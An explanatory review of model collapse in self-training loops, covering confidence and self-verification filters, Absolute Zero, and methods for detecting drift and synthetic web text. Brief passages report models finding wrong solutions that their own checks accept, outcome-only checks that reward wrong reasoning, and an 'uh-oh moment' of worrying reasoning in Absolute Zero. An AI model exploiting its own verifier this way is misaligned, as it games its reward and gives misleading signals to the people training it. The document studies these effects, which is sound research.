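Fu, Wang and colleagues (2025) prove in *Self-Verification Provably Prevents Model Collapse in Recursive Synthetic Training* that a model's own confidence can serve as the filter. They show that errors in a loop grow exponentially without enough real data. Their finite-sample error bounds show that a model that selects outputs by its internal confidence can avoid collapse even when all the training data are synthetic.

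The theorem limits how much worse the loop can get. This is consistent with the argument from the data processing inequality that a closed loop can't gain information about the world, because avoiding collapse only requires the loop to keep the information it has. In the setting that Fu and colleagues analyse, as Sumit and colleagues describe it, the fixed base model scores several candidate answers to each prompt. Like any frozen earlier copy, the base model can restore information that later generations have lost but can't add new information.

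A confidence filter helps keep the training loop near the truth only if it accepts correct answers at a higher rate than wrong ones. If confidence is unrelated to correctness, filtering leaves the ratio of correct to wrong answers unchanged, and if the model is most confident in its misconceptions, filtering lowers that ratio. No proof can remove this condition, because confidence is the only information the filter uses.

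If the loop chose among candidates in proportion to the base model's probability for them, the preference theorem predicts the same sharpening as majority voting, towards the answer to which the base model already gave the highest probability. Both random drift and variety would disappear.

Sumit and colleagues tried a simple version in their trivia loop. In each round they kept the half of the answers the model was more confident in and compared this with keeping a random half. Accuracy after five rounds was almost the same, 56.2% and 56.4%. But on a scale adjusted so that the original model's confidence matched its accuracy, the confidence filter left the model overconfident by 4.6 percentage points, while the random half left it underconfident by 0.3 points. This suggests that a filter can prevent one problem and worsen another, though the confidence filter was run only once. It also doesn't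 test the theorem directly, because the filter chose among answers to different questions instead of several answers to the same one.

### Why checking can be easier than producing

For many tasks, checking an answer is easier than generating one. For example, finding two whole numbers greater than 1 whose product is 8,633 takes some searching, but checking that 89 × 97 is 8,633 takes one multiplication. A training loop can use this gap by generating many attempts and keeping those that pass the check.

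He and colleagues give several examples in which a program does the checking. An integral may be hard to find, but a computer can test a proposed one numerically at several points. Running a set of tests takes moments, even when writing a program that passes them takes skill. The proof checker Lean may need only seconds to verify a proof that took a mathematician years.

The gap is less dependable when a language model checks its own work. *Mind the Gap* (2024) measured how much models' answers to school mathematics problems improve when each model's own checks help to select them. With one method of checking, selection improved the answers of the 7-billion-parameter Qwen-1.5 model by 7.5% in relative terms, but worsened those of the 0.5-billion-parameter model by 1.6% and the 14-billion-parameter model by 6.1%. The 14-billion-parameter model gained 1.8% when it wrote out its reasoning before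 judging.

He and colleagues tested self-checking as a training reward on Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines three or four numbers to reach a target. For example, 3, 7, 8 and 25 can make 90 as 25 × 3 + 8 + 7. They trained two Qwen3 base models, with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, on 4,000 puzzles and tested them on another 1,000. Each model wrote a solution, then judged in response to a second prompt whether the solution was correct, and that judgment became the reward.

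Both models did much better with this reward than with one for confidence. The share of correct verdicts dropped around step 200, as the model found wrong solutions that its own checks accepted, but then recovered and stayed above 50%. True performance kept rising. A version of the smaller model that already followed instructions well went from above 60% accuracy to over 80%. It succeeded with both checking prompts that He and colleagues tried, while the base version succeeded with only one.

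He and colleagues classify this as an external reward, but the model supplies the verdicts, so the only outside information is the puzzles and the prompts. The method works because the model can check a solution's arithmetic more reliably than it can find a solution. Unlike a compiler, a model that judges itself changes during training, and the temporary drop in correct verdicts shows that this change can make its judgments less accurate.

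### Absolute Zero

Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, let a model write its own tasks and used Python to check them. They supplied only one example, a function that returns its input unchanged. Each task consists of a program, an input and an output. Suppose the program doubles a number and adds 3, so an input of 4 gives 11. The model may have to predict the 11, find an input that produces 11, or write the program from several pairs of inputs and outputs. Python computes the correct outputs and checks the model's answers.

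The same model earns a reward for setting good tasks. If its average success rate on a task is s, the reward is 1 − s, except that a task it always or never solves earns nothing. This favours hard tasks that the model occasionally solves. The table shows the average score across programming and mathematics tests.

| Starting model | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B Coder | 35.0% | 40.7% |
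| Qwen2.5-7B Coder | 40.2% | 50.4% |
| Qwen2.5-14B Coder | 40.1% | 53.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 16.0% | 19.2% |

The 7-billion-parameter Qwen model trained only on programming tasks, yet its average mathematics score rose from 23.9% to 39.1%. Some of this gain probably reflects ability the model already had, since an ordinary instruction-tuned Qwen model of the same size scored 37.0%. *GASP* (2026) also points out that Zhao and colleagues chose the best checkpoint from a single training run, which makes the result look somewhat better than that of a typical run.

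Python is used both to filter which tasks enter the training data and to mark the answers. *Survive or Collapse* (2026) tested these roles separately in seven configurations on each of two tasks, one with Python and one with a very small artificial language. Without the filter on incoming tasks, training collapsed irreversibly under every reward design. It collapsed faster when the task-setter's reward used correct answers but the solver's reward came from the model itself. The survey *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026) concludes that collapse is the default outcome when either the data filter or the link between reward and reality fails.

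### What a program cannot check

A verifier program checks only what its author could specify. In Absolute Zero, the model writes a short description for each task that asks for a program, and nothing checks whether that description is accurate. Zhao and colleagues also restrict tasks to programs that always give the same output for the same input, and test this by running each one twice. A program that gives a different answer 1% of the time would pass about 98% of such tests.

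The check also doesn't cover the reasoning behind an answer. Python checks only the final output, so a wrong argument that reaches the right number gets full reward. Zhao and colleagues report that their Llama model occasionally wrote worrying passages in its reasoning, which they call an "uh-oh moment", and they recommend further work on safety.

Checking formal proofs has a similar limit. Lean can confirm that a proof establishes a formal statement, but not that the statement means what a mathematician intended. Google DeepMind's theorem-proving system AlphaProof trained on millions of problems that software had translated into formal language, according to He and colleagues. If a translation changes the meaning of a problem, a valid proof of the translated version solves a different problem from the original.

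Most claims about the world have to be checked against a source because they can't be calculated. A program can check a model's answer that Canberra is Australia's capital only if someone has already given the program the correct answer. Most of what people ask language models to write, such as advice, summaries and explanations, has no single correct answer to check against.

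## Detecting drift when ordinary scores look stable

When no program can check a model's output, developers usually track a summary score, such as accuracy on a benchmark or perplexity on human text. Both are averages, and an average can stay level while the model changes. Perplexity is e raised to the average negative log-probability per token. Suppose that 1% of the tokens in a test text are rare, and that a generation of training makes each of them ten times less probable. This raises the average by 0.01 × ln 10, or 0.023. If every other token becomes 2.4% more probable, the average falls back to where it was and perplexity is unchanged.

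Benchmarks have the same weakness and are also noisy. In the trivia loop, the overall score stayed nearly steady while the score on the questions where the model was most confident clearly fell. With 600 questions and a score near 57%, the standard error is about two points, so a loss of half a point per generation could go unnoticed for several generations. Scores that a model computes from its own output are less reliable than benchmarks, since under majority voting the reward can keep rising while accuracy falls.

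### Comparing the loop with a control

*Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training* ran a self-training loop for five generations on two small open models, Pythia-160M and Gemma-2-2B, alongside a matched control trained on fresh human text. In each generation, the current model wrote about five million tokens from an empty prompt and then trained on them. By the fifth generation, perplexity on held-out human text was 2.13 times the control's for Pythia and 1.46 times for Gemma.

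Even when Pythia trained on human text as a control, its perplexity rose from 23 to roughly 30, so comparing the self-trained model with the original would have made all of a 2.8-fold increase look like the loop's effect. Gemma improved when it trained on human text, so the same comparison would have understated the loop's damage. A flat score could therefore mean that the loop is harmless, or that its losses cancel the gains that the same training on human text would have brought.

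### When the features move

The researchers also examined the models' activations, the lists of numbers that a layer produces at each token. They used sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks that describe each list as a combination of a few entries from a large dictionary and then rebuild the list from that description. The dictionaries for Pythia had between 4,096 and 65,536 entries. Researchers find sparse autoencoders useful because a single entry, or feature, often corresponds to something a person can name.

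An autoencoder trained on the original Pythia reconstructed the activations of later generations less and less accurately, compared with the control. In Gemma, the loss of accuracy was small in an early layer, moderate in a middle one and large in a late one. Training the autoencoder further on each new generation closed most of the gap in both models.

However, Pythia's individual features did not recover. The researchers trained simple classifiers on the features for 35 tasks, such as identifying a text's language or the profession in a biography. Classifiers that used all the features did about as well as in the control, but those limited to the best one, two or five did worse, even after the autoencoder had adapted.

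A simplified autoencoder shows how this can happen. Let the columns of W be the directions in its dictionary, all of length 1 and at right angles to one another, so that it rebuilds activations h as WWᵀh. Now rotate the directions among themselves, giving W′ = WQ, where Q is a rotation and QQᵀ is therefore the identity. Then

W′W′ᵀ = WQQᵀWᵀ = WWᵀ.

The reconstruction is the same for every input, although the individual features have changed. Suppose half the texts are about sport, one feature is +1 for those texts and −1 for the rest, and a second feature is +1 or −1 at random. After a 45-degree rotation, the first new feature is the sum of the old two, divided by √2. Half the time the old values cancel and the new feature is zero, so a classifier that uses only this feature has to guess in those cases and is right 75% of the time overall. A classifier that uses both new features can undo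 the rotation and is always right.

This proves only that an autoencoder can reconstruct its input well without having useful features. In Gemma, adapting the autoencoder mostly repaired the classifiers that used few features. Each lineage ran only once, so part of the difference between the models may be due to chance. Gemma's low-precision arithmetic may also have rounded away some of its smallest updates. Still, anyone who uses a feature found in the first generation to monitor a loop should retest that feature later on labelled examples.

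### Does entropy give a warning?

Perplexity rose visibly in those runs, so they don't show that internal changes come first. Zhang (2026) argues in *Silent Collapse* that they do. Zhang tracked the average entropy of a model's predictions on a fixed set of prompts, along with perplexity on human text. The table shows two runs of GPT-2 (124 million parameters), one of which kept 10% real data in the training mix.

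| Generation | Main run: entropy | Main run: perplexity | 10% real data: entropy | 10% real data: perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.48 | 30.9 | 3.48 | 30.9 |
| 1 | 3.07 | 25.7 | 2.15 | 27.8 |
| 2 | 2.64 | 23.0 | 1.69 | 32.9 |
| 3 | 2.12 | 25.2 | 1.71 | 34.0 |
| 4 | 1.25 | 50.1 | 1.79 | 33.8 |
| 10 | 0.78 | 208.0 | 2.21 | 29.7 |

In the main run, generations 1 and 3 have nearly the same perplexity, but entropy is almost a third lower in generation 3, and perplexity doubles in generation 4. Zhang reports that checkpoints with matching perplexity can also differ widely in their internal geometry, measured partly by how far the model's average representation moves between generations.

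Zhang set a warning to trigger when entropy fell below half its starting value, and defined collapse as perplexity above five times its lowest value. In five runs of a small model on TinyStories, the median warning came in generation 4 and the median collapse in generation 6. Zhang says the warning came first in every run, but the reported quartiles imply that in at least one run it came no earlier than the collapse.

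The GPT-2 figures make the rule look weaker. In the main run, entropy first fell below half in generation 4, when perplexity had already doubled. The rule gave advance warning of collapse there only because collapse was defined as a fivefold increase in perplexity, which came in generation 7. In the run with 10% real data, entropy fell below half in generation 2, yet that model never collapsed. No lineage was trained on human text alone, so nobody knows how far entropy would have fallen without generated text.

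Zhang has only limited evidence for the claim that a model's ability to recover weakens before the damage becomes visible. Zhang took four checkpoints from one TinyStories run and trained each briefly on a mixture that included a little real data.

| Checkpoint | Perplexity after 400 steps, 0.5% real data | Perplexity after 1,600 steps, 10% real data |
|---|---|---|
| Generation 2 | 63.9 | 41.4 |
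| Generation 4 | 57.3 | 36.9 |
| Generation 6 | 92.0 | 37.6 |
| Generation 8 | 123.9 | 38.8 |

Generation 4 recovered better than generation 2. Clear deterioration began at generation 6, by which point the typical run had already collapsed. With the larger amount of real data, all four recovered to similar levels.

Zhang also built a controller that reduces the synthetic share of the data when entropy drops. The controller prevented collapse and ended at a perplexity of 11.9. But a fixed synthetic share of 27%, the controller's average, did better at 10.9, as did randomly shuffling the controller's settings, at 11.6. The benefit seems to come from using less synthetic data, and the entropy signal added no measurable benefit in this setting.

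*SIGMA* uses a related internal sign, a contraction in the spectrum of a model's representations. The spectrum describes how the representations' variation is spread over different directions. Any such sign needs a known false-alarm rate before it can be used as an alarm. *Benchmarking Recursive-Collapse Warning Claims Under Matched False-Positive Control* (Mullett, 2026) tested detectors on financial markets and a simulated film recommender, and required them to raise false alarms in 3 to 7% of healthy cases. None met the requirement. On the recommender, the closest of 105 settings raised false alarms in 1.4% of healthy cases and caught only 11% of the failures. The three warning signs in Mullett's own theory shifted in the predicted direction on average, but too little for the detector built on them to ever raise an alarm. Mullett did not run this test on language models.

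### Richer words, simpler grammar

Counting specific grammatical forms can reveal changes that an overall score hides. In *Self-Training Doesn't Flatten Language — It Restructures It*, Liu (2026) trained five models with 124 million to 2.8 billion parameters on their own text for ten rounds, starting each round from the previous round's weights. Liu chose 17 features in advance and gave each a structural depth from 0 to 3, roughly the number of nested grammatical relations it needs.

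| Feature of GPT-2's text | Depth | Change after ten rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Connecting words such as "however" | 0 | +126% |
| Hedges such as "perhaps" | 0 | +44% |
| Exclamation marks | 0 | −99% |
| Regular past tense | 1 | +80% |
| Irregular past tense | 2 | −52% |
| Passive voice | 2 | −56% |
| Question marks | 2 | −92% |
| Subjunctives | 3 | −53% |

Common measures of complexity rose at the same time. Words became longer, the measured depth of sentence structures increased by 45%, and the share of distinct words in each stretch of 100 rose from 89% to 98%. GPT-2's perplexity on its own text fell from 41.2 to 13.1. A developer who looked only at these numbers would have concluded that the prose was improving and the training loop was stabilizing.

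Across the five models, the correlation between a feature's depth and its rate of decline under self-training was 0.54. When GPT-2 trained on fresh human text instead, the correlation was 0.04. Because this control covers only GPT-2, the fair comparison is with GPT-2's correlation under self-training, which was 0.37. With 17 features, a correlation of that size arises by chance about 14% of the time. The features hardly changed in the control, which is a stronger reason to attribute the decline to self-training.

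Depth is a less certain explanation. In Pythia-1.4B, question marks became 44% more common, and in Pythia-2.8B the depth-2 features fell by only 3% on average, so deep forms did not die out everywhere. The growth of surface markers also depended on the sampling settings. When Liu sampled from GPT-2 at temperature 1 without cutting off unlikely words, surface markers fell by about 11% over five generations and depth-2 features by about 27%. All 32 prompts opened plain statements, which probably made questions rarer. Depth is also not needed to explain why regular verbs replaced irregular ones, since iterated learning predicts this for learners that prefer regular patterns.

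In three shorter runs of GPT-2, the correlation was only 0.09 to 0.18. Liu advises against using the pattern as an early warning on a single short run.

### Forecasting the loss of a rare category

Random sampling tends to remove rare items, but counting them can miss changes in what those items look like. In *Predicting Rare-Mode Collapse in Recursive Generative Training from Single-Generation Calibration*, Zhang, Du and Luhan (2026) trained an image generator on pictures of T-shirts and bags, 20% of them bags. Each round used 72 real pictures and 56 from the previous generator, with random noise added to its internal codes. After six rounds, a classifier still labelled more than 20% of the output as bags, but the most typical bags had fallen to 57% of their original share. The noise had turned some T-shirts into doubtful bags and many typical bags into odd ones.

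Estimating the risk of such a loss directly would mean running hundreds of six-round chains for every setting. Zhang and colleagues instead train many separate models for one generation each, on training sets with different numbers of rare examples, and record how often each model produces the rare category. Probability theory supplies the rest. Suppose that a training set has 128 examples, 40 of them fresh and real, and that 5% of real examples are rare. If the last set happened to contain only three rare examples and the model copies that proportion, the next set will contain on average

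40 × 0.05 + 88 × 3/128 ≈ 4.1

rare examples, with a known spread around that number. Let μ list the probabilities of each count at the start, P the probabilities of moving from one count to another in a round, and h the chance that a model trained at each count fails. If every round works alike, the six-round risk is μP⁶h.

A model counted as failing when the typical rare examples fell below half their original share. For nine of ten kinds of generator on simple two-dimensional data, the forecast probability of failure was off by 2.6 to 5.7 percentage points on average. For the tenth, a standard version of the diffusion method DDIM, it was off by 16.4 points because outliers built up from round to round, which a single generation can't reveal. The calibration also used short pilot chains of several rounds, so the word "single" in the paper's title is not quite accurate. On the clothing pictures,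 the average error was 3.1 points across four settings, compared with 10.8 for a forecast that assumed each model copies its training proportions.

### Finding synthetic text before training

A developer can also check the data instead of the model. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) ran detectors over 5.1 million pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. It estimates that 24% of pages in August 2026 contained text that a language model had written or edited, up from almost none before 2022.

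Detectors make mistakes, so the share of flagged pages needs correcting. If a detector catches a share s of machine-written pages and wrongly flags a share f of human ones, the true share is

(flagged share − f) / (s − f).

For example, if a detector catches 80% of machine-written pages (s), wrongly flags 3% of human-written pages (f), and flags 21.5% of all pages, the true machine-written share is 24%. Researchers can estimate f from pages published before 2022, since people wrote nearly all of them, but they need texts of known origin to estimate s. Both rates vary. One detector caught only 15% of machine-written text in languages other than English, so Visokay and colleagues used it only for English.

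The 24% is well below one half, the level above which extra data help much more slowly in the Gaussian theory of accumulation. But it is a share of pages rather than words, with lightly edited pages counted the same as fully generated ones. Pages from before language models are also included, so the share among new pages is presumably higher. The share was 11.6% on the most central websites and 27.5% on the least central, so developers can partly control it by choosing their sources.

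*SynthSentry* (Myakala, Namburi and colleagues, 2026) scores a whole collection of text by its variety of words, its supply of rare word sequences, and how much three small language models disagree about its probability. The score is the distance from clean human text on these three measures, adjusted for how they normally vary together. When the threshold was set on the same small sample used to define clean text, it wrongly flagged 21% of legal, clinical and encyclopedic documents, against a target of 5%. Setting it on a separate clean sample brought the false alarm rate to between 4.4% and 6.7% in every subject, or four to six documents out of 90.

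When Myakala and colleagues compared generated documents with human ones, the generated document scored higher in 81 to 97% of pairs, depending on the generator. That range is based on 12 documents of each kind per test. Most of the "human" documents in the false-alarm test came from templates, and they never tested text from repeated generations, which may look different. They expect word variety to fall, but it rose in Liu's GPT-2 loop. Their distance measure counts changes in either direction, but a simpler filter that looked only for low variety would not have flagged Liu's text.

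### What the measures need

| Measure | Outside data needed | Largest model tested |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity against a control | Fresh human text in every generation | Gemma-2-2B |
| Autoencoder reconstruction | Human text without labels | Gemma-2-2B |
| Usefulness of single features | Labelled examples | Gemma-2-2B |
| Entropy on fixed prompts | Only the prompts | GPT-2, 124 million parameters |
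| Counts of grammatical forms | None | Pythia-2.8B |
| Forecast for a rare category | Real examples and a classifier for the category | A small image generator |
| Screening a collection of text | Clean text of the same kind | A generator with 135 million parameters |

The measures that need little or no outside data can detect a change, but they can't show whether it is harmful. For example, entropy fell by half in a run that stayed healthy. Linking the grammatical changes to the loop required a lineage trained on human text. A comparison with human text will also miss the misconceptions that the human text contains, which only questions with known answers can reveal.

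All the language models here are tiny by the standards of late 2026, and the autoencoder and grammar experiments used no real data after the start, which few developers would do on purpose. Averages should hide losses in larger models too, because the effect is arithmetic, but the specific thresholds probably won't carry over. A matched control is the most informative check in these studies, but it doubles the compute needed for training, which matters little at five million tokens per generation and a great deal at commercial scale.
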